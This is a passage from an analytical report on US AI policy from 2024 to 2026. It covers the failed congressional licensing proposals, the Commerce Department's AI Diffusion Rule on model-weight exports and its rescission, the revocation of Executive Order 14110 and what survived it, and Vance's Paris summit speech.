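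Congress could also pass AI legislation when the harm was familiar and the victims were easy to identify. In December 2024 the Senate unanimously passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones. It became law in 2025.

The House's bipartisan AI task force, led by California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, published its report on December 17, 2024, two days before Romney introduced his bill. The task force recommended an incremental approach in which existing agencies would regulate AI in their own sectors. It proposed no licence for training or releasing frontier models, and it found limited evidence for restricting models with openly available weights. Lieu and the other Democrats on the task force endorsed the report, so it is hard to blame the absence of licensing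 entirely on Republicans.

### The case that licensing had no path, whoever won

Events in 2024 strongly suggest that licensing had already lost support in Washington before the election. Its supporters had no bill until after the election. Schumer's group received a detailed licensing proposal but left it out of its recommendations. The committee with jurisdiction advanced voluntary standards and self-certification, and the House task force preferred to rely on existing regulators.

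Democrats were also divided over rules much milder than licensing. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, but not to get a licence. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Given this split, Democrats would probably not have united behind requiring government approval for each release.

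The Senate map supports the same conclusion. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats before the election. Republicans gained four, including West Virginia by a very wide margin and Montana by about seven points. Those two were enough for a 51–49 Republican majority, and a narrow Harris victory would hardly have changed either result. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats could more plausibly have won the House, where the Republican majority was only a few seats, but the House cannot pass a law alone.

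The lack of votes for licensing in 2023 and 2024 doesn't necessarily mean it had lost for good. Congress often takes many years to pass a law on a new subject, and Durbin said at the Altman hearing that the Senate was designed to slow things down. ChatGPT had been public for less than two years at the time of the election. The evidence shows that licensing had no chance of passing in that Congress and a poor chance in the next, but it can't rule out that an event such as a serious accident could have changed senators' minds.

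### The case for a Democratic successor

The rival reading is that licensing could still have followed from steps the government had already taken. By the fall of 2024, Commerce had proposed requiring frontier developers to report every quarter, and the AI Safety Institute had signed its first testing agreements. A Democratic president could have continued both without new authority from Congress, then used the results to argue for more regulation. The December bill shows that at least two Republican senators would still have considered that argument after the election.

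Kamala Harris's statements only partly fit this reading. In London in November 2023, as vice president, she announced the creation of the AI Safety Institute and rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. She argued that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of people's well-being, and she called for legislation to strengthen AI safety. She was arguing for binding rules, but not specifically for licensing.

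As a candidate in 2024, Harris talked about AI less, and mostly as a competition to win. In her August convention speech, she promised that America would lead the world in space and artificial intelligence. At a New York fundraiser in September, she said her administration would encourage technologies such as AI and digital assets while protecting consumers and investors. She did not campaign on licensing. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so voters faced a choice about the reporting requirement, though few had heard of it.

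The order, the proposed quarterly reporting rule and the testing agreements were in place on election day, and Harris had helped to present the policy behind them. It is safe to infer that she would have kept the order. Commerce would probably have finished the quarterly rule, but this is less certain because a company could have sued on the ground that the Defense Production Act does not cover test results. Congress had also set most of that Act, including the section on reports, to expire on September 30, 2025. Harris would have needed lawmakers to renew it, and Republicans could have demanded limits on its use for AI in return.

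Explaining how reports could have led to licences requires much more conjecture. A report might have revealed a dangerous model, officials might have found that they had no power to stop its release, and the president might have taken that finding to Congress. The Romney group had already written a bill for such a case. Testing could have become more demanding in the meantime, for example if agencies had bought models only from companies that let the government test them, but a company willing to give up federal sales could have ignored that condition.

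A licensing bill would finally have had to pass the Senate. With 49 Democrats, all in favor, it would still have needed eleven Republicans to reach 60 votes. Graham, Hawley and Moran had each backed some form of licensing or pre-release veto between 2023 and 2024. Romney, another possible supporter, had retired, so Harris would have needed eight more Republicans.

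## What became of the Biden rule that required export licences for AI models?

While senators failed to pass a licensing bill, the Commerce Department wrote a licensing rule for frontier models without needing a vote in Congress. On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers do not let the public download them.

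The rule was the closest the Biden administration came to licensing AI models, but it required licences only for exports. The Trump administration stopped it in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, so no company ever had to obtain a licence under it.

### Export licences and domestic licences

An export licence controls only where a model's weights may go, unlike the domestic licences that senators had proposed. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company could train a model of any size in the United States and release it there without permission. It needed permission to send the weights abroad, to move them from one foreign country to another, or to transfer them to a different user within a foreign country.

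The Commerce Department issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes it to keep a list of sensitive items and require licences to export them.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. A control on model weights can therefore affect an AI company's own employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. It does not affect foreign users who query a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

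### Which models and which countries

The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting requirement. Commerce exempted all open-weight models, and also closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in restricting those closed models when anyone could download a better one. The practical threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

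Because the rule exempted open weights, a company that kept its weights private needed permission to put a copy on a server in Poland, but a company that published them to the whole world, including China, did not. The Commerce Department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. However, the rule gave weaker protection against the most dangerous kind of release than the Romney group's proposals, which did not exempt models with open weights.

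Commerce divided the world into what people commonly called three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, made up the top tier. Companies with headquarters there could generally receive chips and weights in those countries without individual licences.
- Most of the world fell into the middle tier, including Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Commerce capped the number of advanced chips these countries could import and required licences for the weights.
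- China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, formed the bottom tier, where Commerce would generally refuse licences.

A foreign company might also have rented American servers, trained a large model on them and taken the weights home. Commerce told cloud providers to treat some such training as a warning sign. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), a provider was expected to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and to apply for a licence if necessary. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, this in effect restricted renting computing power to Chinese AI developers, because Commerce presumed that certain services would end in an unauthorized export.

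The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 15. The deadline for some data center security requirements was January 2026.

### Running a model in Warsaw

Suppose the compliance date has passed and the rule is in full force. The American company from the earlier sections, which trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps the weights closed, and no open model is as powerful. The company wants to run the model from a data center in Warsaw so that Polish customers get faster answers.

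Sending the weights to Warsaw would be an export even if the company owned the data center and didn't sell the weights to anyone. Because Poland was outside the top tier, the company would have to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence and wait for a decision.

The company would have had several other ways to use the model:

| What the company wants to do | Would it need an export licence for the weights? |
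|---|---|
| Train the model in Texas | No |
| Sell access to Polish customers from servers in Texas | No |
| Run a copy in its own data center in Frankfurt | No, because Germany was in the top tier |
| Run a copy in Warsaw | Yes |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No |

If Commerce refused the licence, the company could serve its Polish customers the same model from a server in Frankfurt, a few hundred miles farther away.

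The rule could do little about misuse by customers. It was better suited to keeping model weights out of places where a rival government might steal them or a middleman might pass them on. Officials could not have used it to block a model's release in America, even if the model gave a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, though they could have done so under the Romney group's bill.

### The fight was mostly about chips

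The strongest objections came from companies that sold chips or computing power. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, complained that the Biden administration had drafted the rule in secret and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out data centers, warned that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors.

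In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected more narrowly. He supported security standards for data centers but opposed the caps on chips for middle-tier countries, many of them friendly to the United States. He argued that customers there would doubt they could get enough computing power and might look to China instead.

Allied governments objected to the rule's ranking of countries. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, which left Poland, Portugal, Greece and 14 others below their neighbors in the EU's single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

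Biden's officials replied that they wanted the most advanced AI training to stay in the United States and allied countries, rather than move abroad as other industries had. They said orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence, an exemption that covered most buyers, such as universities and hospitals. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, pointed to the 120-day comment period and said the next administration might make changes.

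These replies addressed small buyers' concerns better than Poland's. A government planning a national AI industry would care about the cap on large orders, and the comment period only let it ask for better treatment. The officials had a stronger case on where to train frontier models, since a large data center is hard to move.

Very little of this dispute concerned model weights. Few models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and their developers could serve most foreign customers without exporting any weights, whereas chip makers have to ship their products.

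### When did the Trump administration drop the rule?

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations after Trump returned to office, and for almost four months companies had to prepare for its May deadline. Some accounts give the wrong date for its rescission. Rozenshtein, for example, writes that Trump "immediately rescinded the rule on retaking office", but what Trump revoked on January 20, 2025 was Executive Order 14110, a separate measure.

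Commerce's press release on the change exists in two versions. The web version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), is dated May 13 and says Commerce "announced" a rescission. The PDF is dated May 12 and says Commerce "initiated" one. The PDF's wording was more accurate, because an agency generally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one, and Commerce had not done that. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had instead told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.

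Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with new requirements. It also objected to "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to Kharon, a research firm that covers sanctions and export controls. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. These reasons closely matched complaints from industry and allies, and none specifically concerned the licence for model weights.

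### A rule that nobody enforced

Commerce took eighteen months to formally rescind the rule, which left companies unsure what the law required. *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that Aaron Woolf of the Semiconductor Industry Association complained of regulatory uncertainty in June 2025. Officials had told some companies that they could still use the rule's licence exceptions, even though Commerce planned to abolish it.

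On February 26, 2026, Commerce sent a final rule on implementing the AI Action Plan to the White House office that reviews regulations, then withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Commerce had earlier described that project as a way to rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If so, Commerce had to submit it to Congress, which could vote to overturn it. Commerce answered that it had only started rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished.

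GAO decided the question on May 12, 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was final, applied to every company and removed obligations in practice, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO distinguished between choosing which violations to pursue and announcing in advance that nobody would have to obey. That distinction seems right, because an agency that could suspend any rule with a press release would rarely need to formally repeal one.

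If the company in the Warsaw example had sent the weights in June 2025 without a licence, it would have broken a rule that was still on the books, though officials had promised not to enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the government has five years to pursue export violations, so the company could have faced enforcement until June 2030, under a different president. Pillsbury also thought companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. A cautious company might have applied for a licence anyway, or kept its weights in Frankfurt.

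### The formal rescission in November 2026

Commerce published the formal rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect the same day. The rescission was part of a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which formalized the rescission announced in May 2025, according to the BIS website. Commerce stated in the new rule that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

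The new rule removed the control on model weights and a related provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, however, that Commerce kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology.

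Commerce also began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if the exporter knew that the data center would provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Exporters also needed a licence to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient was American-owned. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calculates that the computing threshold was less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule had let companies export as a small order without a licence.

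Both administrations worried about Chinese developers renting American computing power abroad. Biden's officials tried to stop this partly by controlling the models produced in the data centers, while Trump's officials controlled the chips sent to them. When the Trump administration promised a simpler rule in 2025, it gave up licensing model weights as a class but kept export licensing. Even the retreat on models was incomplete, since Commerce used an export letter in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models.

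### Did the change of administration end this licence?

There is strong evidence that the change of administration is why the rule was not enforced. Biden's Commerce Department issued the licence requirement, no court struck it down, and Congress did not vote to repeal it. Trump's Commerce Department stopped enforcement two days before companies had to comply, calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

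A Harris administration would have faced the same protests from Nvidia and the European Union, and Raimondo had already invited changes. It might well have loosened the chip caps, perhaps by moving Poland and the other excluded EU members into the top tier. But almost nobody was campaigning against the control on model weights, so it would have had much less reason to drop that.

The Commerce Department had created the export licence requirement without a new law, so Trump's officials could abandon it without going through Congress. Domestic licensing never became a rule, so the new administration had none to drop.

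## Why was Executive Order 14110 revoked, and what did the revocation end?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, with one line in a list of rescissions, more than thirteen months after promising to revoke it. By then the Republican Party had adopted the promise, and some of the technology investors who opposed the order had endorsed him. The Commerce Department, by comparison, took eighteen months to formally remove the AI Diffusion Rule.

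The revocation ended the only duty Biden had imposed on frontier developers, which was to report to the Commerce Department. Many of the order's other results survived because agencies had already finished the work or had other legal reasons to continue it.

### The campaign against the order

On December 2, 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump pledged at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to cancel it on day one and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens" (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). He claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Secretary of Homeland Security, had used AI to censor political speech. Biden's order told agencies to prevent discrimination by AI systems and to look for ways of labelling AI-generated content, aims that many conservatives distrusted, but it did not tell anyone to censor citizens.

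In July 2024 the promise became party policy. In their platform, Republicans called the order "dangerous", accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas", and promised to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead (Defense One, 2024). The complaints about innovation and ideology were separate and had different remedies. A president worried only about political bias could have deleted the order's civil rights provisions and kept the reports on dangerous capabilities, while one worried only about red tape could have done the reverse. Republicans promised to repeal the whole order. AI was not yet a top concern for voters (Fortune, 2024), so the pledge probably mattered more to people in the technology industry than to the general public.

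Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, focused on the economic argument. In the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2024, he and former senator Phil Gramm contrasted Biden's approach with the Clinton administration's light regulation of the early internet, which they credited with helping American companies dominate the industry. The comparison is a good argument against broad rules for a young industry, but a weaker one against asking a few very large companies whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, because the websites of the 1990s raised no similar question.

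Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that Biden had "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action" by issuing a 110-page order instead of working with Congress. The order gave Trump a target, but some bipartisan work continued. Romney and his three colleagues published their licensing framework nearly six months after Biden signed the order.

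### What Andreessen said Biden officials told him

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Trump in July 2024. They had criticized the order from the start. In a November 2023 letter to Biden, they and other technology figures warned that its definition of a covered model was broad enough to catch small companies and open-source developers. Venture capitalists profit when new companies overtake old ones, so they had good reason to fear rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

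Andreessen later gave a more dramatic reason for supporting Trump. On the podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he said that he and Horowitz had met Biden officials in Washington that May and come away horrified. By his account, the officials told them not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would allow only two or three large companies to operate and would control them closely. He said officials also pointed out that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. He repeated much of the story in a *New York Times* interview in January 2025, without naming the officials.

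Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, responded to the claim on a *New York Times* podcast in March 2025. He said he had met Andreessen once, though he did not know whether it was the meeting in question, and that Andreessen had raised concerns about start-ups and competition. Buchanan disputed that the administration wanted to shut out small companies, pointing to the order's section on competition and its guidance that agencies should buy AI from a variety of vendors. He did not directly deny that some official had made the remarks.

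Nobody has published a recording or notes of the May meetings, but the administration's actions fit Buchanan's account better than Andreessen's. Two months after the meetings, Commerce officials declined to recommend restrictions on open-weight models, which many start-ups depend on, and in January 2025 the department exempted those models from its export rule. An official may have speculated about what the government might do in an emergency, and Andreessen may have taken it for a plan. Either way, his story helps explain why investors fought so hard against a reporting requirement that would have applied to few of their companies. They thought it would lead to much broader government control.

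On December 5, 2024, Trump named David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former PayPal executive, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had co-hosted a fundraiser for Trump in San Francisco that June. After taking office, Trump told Sacks and two other officials to decide what to do about the actions already taken under Biden's order.

### Two orders, three days apart

On January 20, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Executive Order 14110 is the 59th item on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In his introduction, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and climate regulation, but gave no reason specific to AI.

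On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). Many people mistakenly credit this order with revoking Executive Order 14110, and the White House encouraged the mistake. Its fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists revoking Biden's order among the new order's effects. But the new order's text refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", so Trump had already revoked it.

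In a March 17 letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson, Trump confirmed that Executive Order 14148 had revoked Biden's order. The revocation had a side effect because Biden had used his AI order to amend a 2015 Obama order that declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump told Johnson that the emergency remained in effect.

In Executive Order 14179, Trump set a new policy in a single sentence. The United States would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He did not mention safety, though the reference to national security left room for some of the same concerns. He then gave officials three jobs:

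- Sacks, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser had 180 days, until July 22, to submit an action plan.
- The same three advisers had to review immediately everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might conflict with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so. If that took time, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.
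- The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, had 60 days to revise two Biden memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI.

Trump needed the review because revoking an executive order withdraws a president's instructions but doesn't undo what agencies did under them. Guidelines the agencies have already published stay published, and their final regulations stay in force.

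Fortune (2025) pointed out that Trump had not named any policy that was hindering AI development. He had called Biden's measures barriers before asking his advisers to identify the specific measures that were.

### What ended, what survived and what changed

| Measure | Status when Trump took office | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to Commerce on large models and computing clusters | In force, through a mandatory survey | Lost their basis when Trump revoked the order |
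| Quarterly reporting rule | Proposed, not final | Remained on Commerce's agenda in 2025 without taking effect |
| Rule on foreign customers of cloud providers | Proposed, not final | Lost Biden's instruction on AI training, but not Trump's 2021 instruction on checking identities |
| NIST's guidelines on generative AI and secure development | Published and voluntary | Stayed available |
| Rule against discrimination by AI in health programs | Final | Survived, because it rests on the Affordable Care Act |
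| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Published, but not yet binding on grantees | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 |
| National security memorandum of October 2024 | In force | Survived January 20, but Trump ordered a review |
| OMB memorandum M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI | In force | OMB replaced it in April 2025 and kept many safeguards |
| OMB memorandum M-24-18 on buying AI | In force | OMB replaced it in April 2025 |

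The AI Diffusion Rule is not in the table because it did not depend on Executive Order 14110.

The cloud rule began with Trump, who on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Biden later added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. Commerce combined both requirements in one proposal in January 2024, and by December it had listed the project at the final rule stage. The revocation removed the legal instruction for the reporting requirement but left Trump's 2021 order in force.

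The national security memorandum was the most important measure Trump left in place on his first day. Biden had called for it in Executive Order 14110 and issued it on October 24, 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies on testing and directed it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. A companion framework restricted military and intelligence agencies' use of AI. For example, they could not remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

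The memorandum was a separate presidential instruction, so it remained in effect after Trump revoked the order that had called for it. He told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind.

### The quarterly reporting rule

The permanent rule that Commerce proposed in the Federal Register (2024) is the best evidence of what Biden's reporting requirement would have become.

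Commerce kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run and specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. It planned to handle the smaller biological models through a separate survey. For computing clusters, it kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking speed in the definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. The requirement also covered American companies' foreign branches, so a developer could not have avoided it by training overseas.

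Under the system, a company would have emailed Commerce every quarter to say whether it planned a covered training run or cluster in the next six months. If so, Commerce would have sent detailed questions about the model, its security and its test results. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to fix an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything else.

If Commerce had finished the rule in early 2025, and the company from the earlier sections had planned a new run of 3 × 10^26 operations for that August, the company would have had to notify Commerce by April 15, because that notice covered plans up to October 15. If Commerce had sent its questions on May 1, the company would have had to answer by May 31. It would have filed another notice by July 15 and could have started training in August, whatever officials thought of its answers. If it then stopped all work on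 this scale, it would still have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before the duty to report ended.

Commerce took comments until October 11, 2024, and the law firm Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024), the project was at the final rule stage in late December. Trump took office before Commerce published a final version.

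Trump's Commerce Department didn't drop the reporting rule immediately. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reported in September that the department's next regulatory agenda still listed the rule at the final rule stage. This probably means very little, because an agenda entry doesn't commit an agency to act, and the department had missed many of its own target dates on the same list.

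The entry does show that the government still had the legal authority to collect reports from developers. Commerce had cited three authorities for the proposal: the Defense Production Act, a 2012 Obama order that delegates powers under the Act, and Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked only the last, so Commerce could have sent developers another survey under the other two. The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports, and with it the political will to do so.

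### The rules for the government's own AI

OMB published its two replacement memoranda on April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. They bind federal agencies, so they affect a frontier developer only if it sells to the government. They still help show how far the new administration wanted to go, because here it had to write its own rules.

Russell Vought, OMB's director, opened its *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, by urging agencies to adopt AI faster and cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks". Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed the government's slow adoption on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" when the White House (2025) announced the memoranda. But Vought kept much of the structure OMB had built under Biden. Each agency still needed a chief AI officer, and most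 still had to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

He also kept a set of minimum practices for risky uses. Biden's OMB had separated systems that affected people's rights from those that affected their safety, and Vought merged them into a single category called high-impact AI, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. For these uses an agency must:

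- test the system before deployment;
- write an impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system;
- monitor its performance and any harmful effects;
- train the people who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight;
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- collect feedback from users and the public.

Vought put fraud detection in government services on a list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact. A benefits agency that used AI to flag disability claims as possible fraud would have to test the tool, assess its effects on claimants and let a person who lost benefits ask for a human to look at the case. If it had not documented these steps by April 3, 2026, it would have to stop using the tool. These requirements would generally not apply to a chatbot that staff used only to summarize incoming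 letters.

The agency could still avoid the required practices in several ways. It could decide that the flags were not a principal basis for its decisions, as long as an official explained this to the chief AI officer in writing. It could run the tool as a limited pilot. Or the chief AI officer could waive a requirement that created an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency would have to publish a summary of any waiver, but the chief AI officer might not be strict about granting one, since the administration wanted these officers to be "change agents and AI advocates" (ML Strategies, 2025). The practices also do not apply to intelligence agencies, and the whole memorandum excludes AI in national security systems.

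Some of Biden's protections disappeared. M-24-10 had required agencies to look specifically for discrimination by systems affecting people's rights, to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to let them opt out where practicable. The new list doesn't separately require any of these, although the impact assessment must still cover civil rights and unlawful discrimination. Vought also moved the agencies' deadline back sixteen months from December 1, 2024, the date set under Biden.

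The second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI. The memo directs agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI quickly and at a reasonable cost, according to MeriTalk, which covers federal technology. Vought also told agencies to favor American products and to stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission.

This continuity existed because Biden had built on earlier laws and an earlier order, which the revocation left in place. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump himself signed, required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, and a 2022 law required the inventories. Vought also relied on an order on trustworthy AI in government that Trump had issued in December 2020.

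### Was the order a barrier to innovation?

The White House called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and warned that they would "stifle private sector innovation". There is little evidence for this in the case of frontier developers.

In its 2024 proposal, Commerce estimated that the new reports would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. If 15 companies had to report, each would have spent about 333 hours. Even at $500 an hour, the reports would have cost the whole industry $2.5 million a year, while Sam Altman had said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million.

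Commerce wanted the rule, so its estimate may well be too low. The rule's list of topics was open-ended, and officials could have added questions every quarter. Commerce also described the information as "extremely sensitive", and a government database of the leading developers' security measures would have been an attractive target for spies. The estimate probably leaves out much of the cost of red-teaming, though the largest developers had already promised in 2023 to do that. But even ten times the estimate would be small next to the cost of one large model.

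The fear that the order would hurt open-source developers did not come true while it was in force. Meta released Llama 3.1, then its largest open-weight model, in July 2024. Meta reported training it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little more than a third of the order's reporting threshold. Investment in AI companies also grew. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted more than $100 billion in 2024, over 80 percent more than in 2023. Investment might have grown even faster without the order, but it is hard to see a barrier in these figures.

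A stronger argument for revocation concerned what the order might lead to. Commerce itself expected more companies to cross the threshold within a few years unless the department raised it. Senators had already used the same threshold in proposals for a licence and then for a veto. An investor deciding in 2024 whether to fund a developer had to consider the rules that might apply in 2028, and could reasonably worry that the reports would give officials both the information and the desire to impose stricter controls. The White House, however, described burdens that it said already existed.

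Trump also revoked provisions that were meant to help the industry. Biden had told agencies to make it easier for foreign AI experts to get visas, and to set up a pilot program that gave researchers free access to computing power. The National Science Foundation continued the pilot anyway.

Trump ended the reporting requirement when it was only beginning to matter. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took several times 10^26 operations to train. Had Biden's order still been in force, xAI would have had to give Commerce the results of its red-team tests on biological weapons and hacking.

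## What did Vice President Vance argue in Paris in February 2025?

On February 11, 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that governments were too cautious about AI. He promised American leadership, light regulation, AI free from ideological bias and gains for workers. He also suggested that large AI companies were asking for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors. If he was right, that would be a stronger argument against licensing than against anything Biden had required.

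### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The Paris meeting was the third in a series, after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and South Korea's summit in Seoul in May 2024. Both earlier meetings focused on the risks of AI, and the United States signed the main declaration at each. In Seoul, leading developers also promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models.

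France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Britain had limited its summit to 100 people from 30 countries, while France drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment and announced commitments of more than €109 billion. The hosts had therefore moved the subject from safety to opportunity before Vance arrived, but he went further and treated concern about safety as an obstacle to progress.

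### DeepSeek and the case for speed

On January 20, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and chip purchases. On January 27, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

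Vance warned his Paris audience about cheap, subsidized technology from authoritarian countries, and gave surveillance cameras and 5G equipment as examples. He did not name DeepSeek, but his supporters made the connection. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* used the "DeepSeek moment" to argue that heavy regulation of American companies would let autocratic governments fill the gap, and that free speech, privacy and American profits would suffer.

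DeepSeek's success shows that a Chinese developer could get close to the frontier, but not that safety rules had slowed American developers, who needed nobody's permission to train or release a model at home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued instead that January that the release made export controls on chips more important.

DeepSeek also exposed a weakness in Biden's approach that Vance could have cited. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the underlying model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about 3 percent of Biden's reporting threshold. An American company could have trained a similarly capable model without reaching the threshold.

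### The four priorities

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes and set out four priorities near the start, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

Vance wanted American AI to remain the "gold standard" worldwide and the United States to be the partner that other countries chose. He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful systems were built in America, with chips designed and manufactured there. Making the chips domestically was still an ambition, since Nvidia relied mainly on factories in Taiwan. Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to work with allies to close off adversaries' access. He objected to regulation that he thought would hold back American companies, but not to export controls. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule, which still ranked most members of the European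 Union below America's closest partners.

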